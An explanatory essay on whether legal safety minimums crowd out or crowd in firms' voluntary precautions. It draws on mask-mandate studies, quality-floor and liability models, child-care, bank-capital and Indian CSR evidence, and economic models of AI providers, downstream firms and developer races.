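In 2020, the World Health Organization worried that masks would create a false sense of security. The concern goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that safer cars lead to riskier driving. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* describes a version of his theory in which each person aims for a certain level of risk. If people always returned exactly to that level, they would cancel all the benefit of any protection they noticed.

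*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection. By contrast, *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, a study from the Netherlands, found no sign that people took more risks when they wore masks.

*Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Seres, Balleyer and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment that found the opposite of risk compensation. People kept farther away from someone wearing a mask than from someone without one. The mask may have signalled that the wearer wanted others to keep their distance. A mandate would weaken that signal, because a mask that everyone has to wear reveals little about what the wearer wants. Masks may therefore crowd in distancing when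 they are voluntary, but less so once they are compulsory.

Mandates may also affect how often people go out, which an experiment on distance can't measure. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* used phone location data and found that Americans spent less time at home and visited public places more after mask mandates. But governments often changed several rules at about the same time, so some of the extra trips may have been due to reopening.

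The phone data and the field experiment are compatible. People may feel safe enough to go shopping more often and still keep their distance from masked strangers in the queue. The phone data alone can't show whether the extra trips outweighed the protection from masks. The earlier evidence that US mask mandates reduced cases and deaths suggests that the extra trips didn't outweigh it.

### Why organisations may respond differently

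Experiments can isolate how a person reacts to one rule, and repeated surveys can track how the same person's attitudes change. An organisation's reaction also depends on who makes its decisions and who imposes the rule.

In Falk and Kosfeld's main experiment, a principal chose to restrict a particular agent, and many agents took this as a sign of distrust. In another version, the experimenters set the minimum of 10 for everyone, and agents gave more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum. A law that covers a whole industry is more like this general rule, so it may cause less resentment than the main experiment suggests, though an inspector who singles out one firm could cause more.

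Within a firm, the employee who resents a rule is often not the manager who sets the safety budget. Engineers may stop volunteering ideas once safety becomes a matter of paperwork, while the firm keeps spending more than the law requires for commercial reasons, such as its reputation with customers. Or staff may remain conscientious while managers cut everything the law doesn't require.

Firms may also be more likely than parents to treat a fine as a price, because managers routinely compare costs. The size of the penalty and the threat of something worse, such as losing a licence, could matter more to firms than any feeling of obligation. A firm that has hired safety staff and written procedures may also maintain its precautions after the people who introduced them lose enthusiasm or leave.

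## Minimum standards in other industries

Firms often do more for safety than the law requires, usually because it is profitable. Whether they keep doing so after the law becomes stricter depends on why they did it.

Firms sometimes take voluntary precautions for reasons unrelated to the law. Pollution can be a sign of waste, so a factory that cuts it may also cut its costs. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon considers this as one explanation for voluntary environmental programmes. A new minimum standard doesn't weaken this motive, and it doesn't weaken the fear of being sued unless the law shields compliant firms from lawsuits.

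A minimum standard can weaken a firm's reputational motive for safety. A firm that inspects its machines five times a year stands out if its rivals never do, but not once the law requires everyone to inspect five times. It can then inspect more often to stand out again, or stop using safety to attract customers. Staff may react similarly. The economists de Bettignies and Robinson argue that firms profit from letting socially responsible employees fix social problems. A standard that solves the problem leaves those employees less to do, so the firm may prefer a weak rule that it can exceed, and in some settings it lobbies for one.

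A minimum standard can also give firms a new reason to exceed it. If the penalty for falling short is severe, a firm will keep a safety margin above the minimum, and it will raise its own level of safety when the minimum rises.

### Two firms and a quality floor

Economists have mainly studied the case where customers pay for quality. In the standard model, two firms each pay to develop a product of a certain quality and then sell it. Customers agree on which product is better, but some will pay more for quality than others. One firm chooses a much lower quality than the other because similar products would lead to a price war.

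*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) finds that a minimum standard crowds in voluntary quality. When the law forces the weaker firm to improve, its product becomes a closer substitute for the better firm's, which pushes prices down. The better firm already meets the standard, but it raises its own quality to restore some of the difference in quality.

*Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) changes one assumption in Ronnen's model, in which firms compete on price. Here, firms decide how much to produce, and the price is whatever sells that output. Even a mild minimum quality standard then reduces total welfare, meaning the sum of customers' gains and firms' profits.

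The table compares the two cases when the law requires the lower-quality firm to raise its quality by 50%. The cost of developing a product grows with the square of its quality, and customers' willingness to pay for quality is spread evenly from zero upwards. Quality is scaled so that the higher-quality firm chooses 100 under price competition with no minimum standard.

| | Competition on price | Competition on quantity |
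|---|---|---|
| Weaker firm's quality | 19 → 29 | 36 → 53 |
| Better firm's quality | 100 → 101.8 | 99.5 → 100.3 |
| Customers' total gain from buying | +16% | +12% |
| Combined profits | −17% | −31% |
| Total welfare | +4% | −3% |

So Valletti's result reverses the conclusion about welfare, but the better firm still responds in the same direction. The response is small. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, calculate that under quantity competition the better firm adds at most 0.055 units of quality for each unit its rival adds.

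A minimum quality standard lowers welfare when firms compete on quantity, because the market has less inefficiency for the standard to correct. Firms that have committed to a limited output have less reason to fear a price war, so they don't need to make their products so different. The standard then adds development costs without making competition much fiercer. Which model fits depends on the industry. Napel and Oldehaver mention winemakers and airlines, which can change their output from season to season but their quality only over years.

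They also point out that the welfare loss can disappear if the firms might otherwise collude, because a minimum standard gives the better firm more reason to break the agreement.

Neither welfare figure in the table includes harm to outsiders, which is the usual reason for a safety rule. Ronnen argues that the case for a floor is stronger when safer products also benefit people who don't buy them. *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) adds environmental damage to Valletti's model and finds that a binding floor is justified if the damage matters enough.

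### When the better firm cuts back

In these models, the better firm raises its quality because only quality distinguishes it from its rival. In Garella (2003), *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, customers also prefer one brand or design to another. This protects both firms from a price war, so the better firm has less need to set its quality apart from its rival's. When the rival improves, the better firm loses some customers and has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of developing a better product, so it lowers its quality.

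Garella's formula for the better firm's quality is

*q*₁ = (3*t* − *q*₂)/(9*t* − 1)

where *q*₂ is the weaker firm's quality and *t* measures how strongly customers prefer their own brand. If *t* is 1, the better firm cuts its quality by one eighth of its rival's increase. If *t* is only 0.25, it cuts by four fifths. The next table uses the lower value, assumes that quality costs the weaker firm 20 percent more, and multiplies all qualities by 1,000.

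| | No floor | Floor of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Better firm's quality | 467 | 440 |
| Weaker firm's quality | 167 | 200 |
| Better firm's share of sales | 70% | 66% |
| Average quality of products sold | 377 | 358 |

Under the floor, the weaker firm raises its quality by 33 units and the better firm cuts its own by 27, so their combined quality rises slightly. But the better firm sells more than twice as much, and some of its customers switch to the weaker product, so the average customer ends up with a worse product than before.

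*Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard* (Farzin and Akao, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion for environmental quality. In its model, a minimum standard set between the two firms' quality levels always makes the lower-cost firm reduce its effort.

A third competitor can have the same effect even without brand preferences. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino 2006) describes a 1998 model by the economist Carlo Scarpa in which three firms compete on price. When a minimum standard forces the lowest-quality firm to improve, the middle firm raises its own quality to stay distinct. The top firm then faces closer competition, earns less from being the best, and lowers its quality. When firms compete on quantity instead, Pezzino finds that the middle firm lowers its quality slightly, the top firm raises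 its quality slightly, and average quality rises.

In theory, either crowding in or crowding out can happen, depending on details a regulator may not know. Crowding in is most likely where a few firms compete fiercely on price and customers care almost only about quality.

### Voluntary effort to head off a law

Firms may also take precautions to persuade people that they don't need a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as deterrence. Consumers must spend time and money to campaign for a law, so firms can prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing enough that the law is no longer worth the trouble.

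Suppose people who live near a group of factories gain $1 million from each unit of pollution the factories cut. Campaigning for a law that would require a cut of 10 units costs them $4 million. If the factories do nothing, the law is worth $10 million to the residents, so they campaign for it. If the factories voluntarily cut slightly more than 6 units, the law would add less than $4 million of benefit, so the residents don't campaign. The factories then avoid the cost of cutting almost 4 more units.

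If the law passes anyway, this motive disappears. A law that requires 10 units still reduces pollution, since the factories must do more than before. But if politicians agree on 5 units and promise never to return to the subject, the factories can drop from 6 units to 5, and the law increases pollution. If the residents could still campaign for 10 units at the same cost, the threat of a stronger law would give the factories a reason to stay above 6.

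Maxwell and colleagues tested the effect of the threat of regulation on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely new regulation was, and found that firms reduced their releases when membership grew. But people who join conservation groups are also customers, employees and neighbours, so firms may also have been responding to them directly.

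Voluntary programmes seem to reduce demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Modest environmental programmes by firms made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, especially when every company in the industry took part.

Early voluntary effort can also lead regulators to set a lower minimum standard. In Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets the minimum. The regulator then chooses a lower minimum than it otherwise would, and welfare falls. A study that only compared the leading firm's effort before and after the law would find no drop and so miss the harm, which comes from the lower minimum.

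### Liability above the floor

A firm that may have to pay for accidents has a reason to take care whatever the regulations require. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows how liability and regulation work together. The regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could cause, so it has to set the same minimum standard for all. Firms know their own risks, but they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay the full damages, so liability alone leads them to take too little care. With both in force, each firm meets the minimum standard and takes more care if liability makes it worthwhile.

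In Shavell's numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. A firm that spends *x* dollars on care has an accident with probability *e*<sup>−0.1*x*</sup>. If each firm has assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued after an accident, the most dangerous firm expects an accident to cost it 0.9 × $80,000, or $72,000. It spends $88.82 on care, the point at which another dollar would save only a dollar in expected damages. If it always had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would spend $92.10.

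The best floor in this case is $70, lower than the $86.12 that would be best without liability. It affects only the firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability already leads the others to spend more.

If the law excuses firms from liability when they meet the minimum standard (a compliance defence), the most dangerous firm no longer gains anything by spending more on safety than the standard requires.

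| Rules for the most dangerous firm | Spending on care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of $70 and liability | $88.82 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Floor of $70, no liability for firms that comply | $70.00 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Floor of $86.12, no liability for firms that comply | $86.12 | 1 in 5,500 |

When a compliance defence protects firms that meet the minimum standard from liability, they take no more care than the standard requires, and an accident is more than six times as likely. The regulator could set a low standard only because liability gave firms a reason to exceed it. If lawmakers introduce a compliance defence, they need to raise the standard as well, and even then the most dangerous firms take less care than before.

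A defence can increase care if firms get it only by meeting a demanding optional standard. When the firm in the example spends $88.82 on care, it still expects to pay $10 in damages, so it would spend up to $98.82 on care to be free of liability. It would therefore choose to meet an optional standard of $92, which would make it safer.

Shavell notes that compliance with regulations generally doesn't protect a firm from liability, but there are exceptions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it ruled that the agency's approval of a drug's label didn't bar a patient from suing over inadequate warnings.

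Liability keeps firms taking voluntary care only if they expect to pay damages. When Shavell lowers the firms' assets to $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit to 50 percent, the floor rises to $86.12 and no firm spends more than that. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, therefore gives regulation a larger role where damages could exceed a firm's assets or where victims might not sue. He also considers who knows more about the danger. In an extension of the 1983 example, the best floor rises from $70 to $81 when the regulator knows that every firm could cause $10,000 more harm than the firms expect.

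### What firms did when the minimum rose

Child care is a good test of these theories because US states set their own minimum standards and have changed them at different times. V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, used census data on child-care businesses from 1987, 1992 and 1997. They compared changes in states that tightened their rules with changes elsewhere, and followed the same centres over time where possible. As a measure of quality, they used accreditation by a national association, which is voluntary and has stricter requirements than state licensing.

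Stricter rules raised the quality of childcare, especially in richer areas, but reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer ones. When a state allowed one fewer child per member of staff, the number of centres fell by about a tenth. Requiring an additional year of education for directors reduced the number by 3 to 4 percent.

The rise in quality fits Ronnen's prediction that a minimum standard can raise quality even at firms already above it. But average quality also rises if the worst centres close and the others change nothing. If two of ten centres are accredited and one of the other eight shuts, the accredited share rises from 20 to 22 percent. Following individual centres helps separate the two effects, but it can't show what happened to children whose centre closed. Some may have gone to informal carers whom the rules didn't cover, which would offset part of the gain.

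Banking offers a more direct measure of effort above the minimum. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Most banks hold more capital than required. British supervisors set a separate requirement for each bank and changed it from time to time. *The Impact of Capital Requirements on Bank Lending*, by Jonathan Bridges and colleagues (2014), uses changes made between 1990 and 2011 to study how banks responded.

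When a bank's capital requirement rose, its margin above the minimum shrank at first, but the bank gradually rebuilt it. Suppose a bank must hold capital worth 10 percent of its risk-weighted loans and holds 13 percent. If the requirement rises to 11 percent, the bank still complies, but to rebuild its margin it must raise its capital to 14 percent. A study of only the first few months would miss the rebuilding.

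Banks have a strong reason to rebuild their margin above the requirement, since an unexpected loss can push a bank below the requirement and lead its supervisor to intervene. As they adjusted, banks slowed their lending to companies and home buyers in the year after a requirement increased, though loan growth mostly recovered within three years.

The clearest case of crowding out comes from India, which since April 2014 has required companies above a certain size to spend at least 2 percent of their profits on social causes. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that companies that had already been giving before the law applied to them reduced their spending afterwards. An earlier version of the study estimated the fall at 67 percent, according to Columbia Business School.

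A minimum below what companies already spent can't explain this on its own, because those companies could have kept spending the same amount. A two-thirds cut would take a company that gave 6 percent of its profits down to the 2 percent minimum, and one that gave 3 percent down to 1 percent, below the minimum. In the law's early years, companies could explain a shortfall instead of spending the missing amount. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of India's 100 largest companies were still spending less than 2 percent.

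The most likely reason is that giving no longer improved a company's reputation. Columbia Business School reports that one executive said charity had been "a big reputation builder" but was now a matter of legal compliance. The companies also spent more on advertising after the law, as they would if they needed another way to impress customers. The earlier version of the study suggested instead that the law had weakened managers' own desire to do good, which may have contributed but doesn't explain the extra advertising.

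The Indian study doesn't settle whether the law reduced giving overall, because companies that had given nothing now had to start. Charity is also a poor guide to precautions that protect the firm itself. A company loses little by cutting donations that no longer win it customers, but a bank that cuts its capital is more likely to fail.

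## Models of AI developers under a safety floor

The safety of an AI product usually depends on at least two companies, whereas a bank decides for itself how much capital to hold. One company, the provider, trains a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm adapts it, for example to summarize doctors' notes. Either can do part of the safety work, so a rule for one may lead the other to do less.

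Researchers who model safety floors disagree about which firms do less safety work in response. In one model, the provider leaves safety work to a regulated downstream firm and safety can fall, whereas in another, downstream firms leave it to a regulated provider and safety never falls. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the provider earns money.

### Two firms and one product

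The model by Laufer and colleagues, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, has one provider and usually one downstream firm. The provider moves first and chooses how safe to make its AI model. The downstream firm then adds to that level of safety and sells the finished product, and the two firms share the revenue in fixed proportions. The law can set a safety floor for the provider's AI model, for the finished product, or for both. If either firm would lose money, it withdraws and neither earns anything.

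The firms also invest in performance. In the simplest case, work on one doesn't change the cost of the other, so safety can be analysed alone. Let *x* be the safety that the provider adds and *y* the safety that the downstream firm adds. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of what it adds:

- Provider's payoff: (*x* + *y*)/2 − *x*²
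- Downstream firm's payoff: (*x* + *y*)/2 − *y*²

With no rule, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. For the provider, extra safety costs 2*x* per unit and brings in 0.50 per unit, so the provider stops at *x* = 0.25. The downstream firm also stops at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625, or 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the downstream firm to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that, but the provider can now add nothing and leave the downstream firm to do all the work or give up the product. If it complies, the downstream firm receives 0.245 in revenue and spends 0.2401. The remaining 0.0049 is slightly more than it would get by giving up the product, so it complies. The provider earns 0.245 without spending anything, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

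Without the law, the provider wouldn't profit from adding nothing, because the downstream firm would still add only 0.25 and the provider would earn 0.125 instead of 0.1875. The floor makes adding nothing profitable because it guarantees that someone will fill the gap.

The downstream firm is further from giving up when the calculation includes performance. Performance earns it another 0.1875, so the floor cuts its total payoff by about half.

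### Which floors backfire

If the provider invests nothing and the downstream firm just meets a floor *f*, the provider earns *f*/2. If it invests as much as it did without a floor, it earns 0.1875, so it stops investing when *f* is above 0.375. Safety without a floor is 0.5, so a floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A floor above 0.5 raises safety whatever the provider does, because the product has to meet it.

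| Floor on the downstream firm alone | Provider adds | Downstream firm adds | Safety | Provider's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |

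Safety falls most, by a quarter, when the floor is just above 0.375. The loss shrinks as the floor approaches the level the firms would have reached by themselves. Above 0.5, the provider adds only enough to keep the downstream firm in business.

A provider with a larger share of the revenue does more of the safety work without a floor, so it has more to cut when one is imposed. Floors between about 0.30 and 0.50 backfire if the provider receives 80 percent of the revenue, but only those between 0.45 and 0.50 do if it receives 20 percent.

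Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one safety floor backfires whenever costs are quadratic, as here, and each firm would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. They also let the firms negotiate their revenue shares after learning the rule. In 49,686 simulated games, they tried three ways of settling the negotiation, and some floors backfired under all three.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer compares the situation to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know every restaurant must do a final one.

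With a floor of 0.49, the downstream firm's effort rises by 0.24 while the provider's falls by 0.25, and the product becomes less safe. A regulator who inspected only the downstream firm would think the floor had worked. The provider relaxes because the downstream firm has to do the work, whereas people in an epidemic relax because an order has made them safer.

In this model, writing current practice into law is the risky choice if the duty falls on downstream firms alone, even though firms already comply.

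### Floors on both firms

A second floor, on the provider, can prevent the backfiring even if it also looks slack. Suppose the law requires the provider to add at least 0.25, the amount it would add with no rule. The provider can no longer do less and leave the rest to the downstream firm, so the downstream firm adds its usual 0.25 and safety stays at 0.50. A token requirement isn't enough, because with floors of 0.10 on the provider and 0.45 on the product, the provider cuts its effort to 0.10 and safety falls to 0.45.

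Higher floors can make both firms better off. Suppose the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1.0. Each firm then adds 0.5, receives 0.5 in revenue and spends 0.25. Safety doubles, and each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

The firms wouldn't do this by themselves, because each pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only half the revenue that effort creates. The table gives the provider's payoff first and the downstream firm's second.

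| | Downstream firm adds 0.25 | Downstream firm adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider adds 0.25 | 0.1875, 0.1875 | 0.3125, 0.125 |
| Provider adds 0.5 | 0.125, 0.3125 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Each firm earns more by adding 0.25, whatever the other does. They could promise each other to add 0.5, but the downstream firm moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The provider knows this, so it doesn't add 0.5 either. The two floors make the promise credible, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device. Firms in this position might even ask to be regulated.

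The firms in the model can agree only on how to split revenue. If they could also write safety levels into an enforceable contract, they could reach 1.0 without a law. The case for regulation as a commitment device is therefore strongest where a court would find it hard to verify how much safety work each firm had done. But a regulator would have much the same difficulty, and the model assumes that the regulator can measure safety accurately.

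The firms also wouldn't agree on which law to ask for. A floor of 1.0 on the downstream firm alone produces the same safety, but the provider earns 0.414 instead of 0.25 and the downstream firm earns nothing. So a provider that supports strict rules for the companies that use its models may not accept rules for itself.

A floor on the provider alone never backfires in this model. If the provider must reach 0.4, the downstream firm still adds 0.25, and safety rises to 0.65. This result assumes that downstream work builds on the provider's. Laufer and colleagues note that adapting a model to improve its performance can weaken its safeguards, especially when the developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If that happens, the final product may be unsafe even though the provider's model was safe.

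### Downstream firms that compete and bargain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no floor that lowers total safety. The model has one provider and at least two competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a penalty, so the agencies have a reason to pay for safety even before any law requires it.

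The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each downstream firm then negotiates a fee for using the model, decides how much further safety training to do, and finally chooses how much to produce. The provider's data help every firm, but they are less relevant to a travel agency than the agency's own. If the provider uses *n* data points and a firm adds *k*, the safety training of that firm's product amounts to

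*k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>

where ρ is between zero and one and measures how well the provider's data transfer to the firm's task. Accidents become less frequent as this total rises, but each addition helps less than the one before. A firm therefore trains its product up to the point where a little more would cost more than it saves. Call that level *K*. Tsoy proves that the firm adds

*k* = max(0, *K* − *n*<sup>ρ</sup>)

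Total safety is therefore the larger of *K* and *n*<sup>ρ</sup>. When a floor raises the provider's contribution, each downstream firm cuts its own training by the same amount, so the offset rate is 100 percent until the firm does no training.

The offset is one for one in safety, but not in data. Suppose 40 firms use the model, ρ is one half, *K* is 20, and every data point costs the same. The provider charges a flat fee that captures half of each firm's gain from using the model. Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider chooses 100 data points if there is no rule.

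| Provider's data points | Provider's contribution to safety | Each firm adds | Total safety | Data points collected by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no rule) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 500 |
| 225 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 425 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| 900 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 900 |

A floor that makes the provider collect four times as much data doesn't make any product safer, but it cuts the industry's data costs by a fifth because the provider does once what 40 firms had each been doing separately. The firms save more on their own data than they pay in higher fees, and together gain the value of 200 data points, while the provider loses 100. A rule can therefore be worthwhile even if its offset rate is 100 percent, though not as a way to make products safer.

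With only a few downstream firms, the same floor would waste money. With ten firms and *K* still at 20, the provider would collect only about 6 data points without a rule, and the firms would collect 175 between them. A floor of 400 would make the provider collect about 394 more to replace the firms' 175.

A floor on the downstream firms, by contrast, never leads the provider to do less. In the example, if the firms' products must reach 30 instead of 20, each firm adds 20 data points instead of 10, and the provider still uses 100. A floor below *K* changes nothing. Very strict floors, however, may lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

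Competition also affects how much firms spend on safety without a rule. A safer product has lower accident costs, which helps a firm take customers from its rivals. Firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. With five firms, moderately similar products and accident costs that fall in inverse proportion to training, *K* is about 50 percent higher than the level that would maximize combined profit. But tougher competition reduces profits, so adding competitors can lower each firm's *K*.

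### Why the two models disagree

The two models place crowding out at opposite ends of the supply chain.

| | Floor on the provider | Floor on downstream firms |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Downstream firm keeps adding the same amount, so safety rises | Provider may stop investing, so a weak floor can lower safety |
| Tsoy | Downstream firms cut back one for one until they add nothing | Provider never cuts back, so safety stays the same or rises |

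The left-hand column depends on how the value of extra safety changes as a product gets safer. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, another unit of safety brings in the same revenue however safe the product already is, so the downstream firm has no reason to do less when the provider does more. In Tsoy's model, further training prevents fewer accidents if the product is already fairly safe. This assumption seems more realistic for common errors. For example, a travel agency has less left to fix if the chatbot it buys already avoids giving legal advice.

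The right-hand column is harder to explain. Tsoy attributes the backfiring to the earlier model's simplified quadratic costs and its lack of explicit downstream competition and bargaining. But Laufer and colleagues did allow bargaining over revenue shares, and backfiring still occurred. The important difference seems to be when the firms bargain and what the payment depends on.

Their example shows this if the costs and revenue stay the same but the firms negotiate a flat fee after the provider has invested, so that each gets half of what the downstream firm can still earn. With no rule, the provider adds 0.25 to safety. The downstream firm now keeps all the revenue from any further safety, so it adds 0.5, and the total is 0.75. A floor of 0.49 on the downstream firm changes nothing. If the provider added less, the product would be worth less to the downstream firm, and the provider would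 bear half of that loss through a lower fee. A floor of 0.9 leads the provider to add 0.3 instead of 0.25, because its contribution now saves the downstream firm more expensive work.

So a floor can backfire only if the provider can leave safety work to its customers without earning less from them. Neither quadratic costs nor a lack of competitors is enough. A provider that takes a fixed share of revenue can do this, and one that charges a published price per use may be able to as well, since the price is the same however much a customer spends on safety. A large customer that negotiates its own contract can more easily demand a discount for an unsafe model. Weak downstream rules are therefore probably more dangerous for small firms that buy at list prices, unless they can easily switch to another provider.

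Tsoy argues that rival providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, because they improve only the deal a customer could get elsewhere. But firms that build on a freely available model would generally have less safe products, because nobody invests in safety on their behalf.

Both models also treat the two firms' safety work as interchangeable. Fast Company Middle East gives the example of a company that summarizes clinical notes. The company can test its product with doctors but can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the general-purpose AI model, and that model's provider can't anticipate every clinical use. When firms can't replace each other's safety work, regulating the provider gives downstream firms less reason to cut back on their own. But if the provider cuts back, the loss may be greater than in the two models, because the downstream firm can meet its own floor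 without making up for the provider's cuts.

### Developers in a race

Developers also compete, and one that takes time over safety may lose to one that doesn't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two developers for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer saves that cost and moves faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over many races, developers copy the strategies that earn more.

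The table is based on unsafe developers being 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. A prize won at the safe speed is worth 1, and a prize won at the faster speed is worth 1.5, because the developer can start the next race sooner. The table leaves out the small costs and earnings along the way.

| Chance of disaster | Each earns if both are safe | Each earns if both are unsafe | An unsafe developer earns against a safe one |
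|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At a 90 percent risk, both developers choose safety without a rule. At 60 percent, they would be better off if both chose safety, but each gains by cutting corners. At 20 percent, they earn more if both take the risk. Individual and joint interests conflict at risks between 33 and 78 percent.

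Han and colleagues first consider a penalty that slows every unsafe developer. It can prevent corner-cutting when the risk is moderate, but an effective penalty also makes developers play safe when the risk is low. At a 20 percent risk, that cuts their earnings by a sixth, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by penalizing unsafe developers only in dangerous races, but it may not know how dangerous a new technology is until people are using it.

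The proposed solution is a voluntary pledge. Before a race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both do. If a developer breaks its commitment, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. Developers that refuse to commit face no penalty, but they can't use their refusal to overtake a careful rival, because developers willing to commit take precautions only if their rival commits too.

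When the risk is 60 percent, two developers that keep their commitments earn 0.50 each, while one that refuses to pledge ends up in an unsafe race and earns 0.30, so pledging spreads. When the risk is 20 percent, two developers that refuse earn 0.60 each, so refusing spreads instead. Developers learn from what succeeds, so the better outcome can prevail without anyone knowing the risk in advance.

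The scheme still needs enforcement. At a 60 percent risk, a developer that commits and then cheats would earn 0.60 if unpunished, compared with 0.50 for keeping its promise. In the simulations, some of these cheats survived when penalties were weak. Unlike a penalty on all unsafe work, the scheme depends on promises, and it crowds in voluntary precaution by making a rival's promise safe to rely on.

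The argument for letting developers refuse depends on who suffers in a disaster. In the model, only the developers who took the risk lose anything. Suppose a disaster also harms outsiders, whose loss is *h* times the developers' own. Unsafe races then benefit society only if the risk of disaster is below 1/(3(1 + *h*)).

| Outsiders' loss compared with the developers' | Highest risk at which unsafe races are still worthwhile |
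|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Equal | 17% |
| 10 times as large | 3% |
| 100 times as large | 0.3% |

The developers' incentives don't change, so they still refuse to commit at any risk well below 33 percent. If outsiders lose 100 times as much as the developers, the voluntary scheme permits races with a 10 percent chance of disaster, although the limit should be 0.3 percent. In those races, penalizing all unsafe developers would no longer be over-regulation. The pledge works well when developers bear the consequences of their mistakes, but it doesn't make them account for losses to others.

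### Whether buyers pay for safety

In all three models, developers have a selfish reason to be careful. Safer products bring in more revenue in the first, reduce accident costs in the second, and make the developer less likely to lose the prize in the third. That assumption is plausible when a chatbot insults customers or invents a refund policy, since the company using it soon finds out. It is least plausible for a catastrophe that mainly harms people who never bought the product. A company that buys a coding assistant, for example, gains little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon.

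Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, so a firm can judge what the next batch of data is worth. A firm that has never seen a catastrophe can't similarly measure how much a precaution has reduced the chance of one.

In the example from Laufer and colleagues, if a unit of safety brings in less revenue, both firms provide less safety when there is no rule, and the range of floors that backfire shrinks in proportion.

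| Revenue from a unit of safety | Safety with no rule | Floors on the downstream firm that backfire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

If buyers pay nothing for safety, the provider has no voluntary safety effort to cut, so any floor the firms can afford raises safety by its full amount. Suppose buyers pay 0.1 for a unit of safety that is worth 1 to society. The best level of safety is then 1.0, but the firms reach only 0.05 on their own. Even a floor of 0.1, a tenth of the best level, is too high to backfire. A weak rule is therefore most dangerous for harms that the market already discourages, where a rule is least needed.

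The same change removes the firms' reason to welcome regulation. With floors of 0.5 and 1.0 and a revenue of only 0.1 per unit, each firm loses 0.20 on safety and earns 0.1875 from performance, so both would withdraw the product. Floors of 0.4 and 0.8 would leave each firm a small profit, but much less than it would earn with no rule, so firms would resist such floors even though society would benefit.

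Liability can bring the firms' interests closer to society's by making them pay for harm to others. Tsoy finds that moving part of an existing liability from downstream firms to the provider doesn't affect safety, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Additional liability raises investment if safety training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly makes AI less profitable and leaves less reason to invest in it. As in Shavell's model, liability also has little effect on harm too large for the company to pay for.

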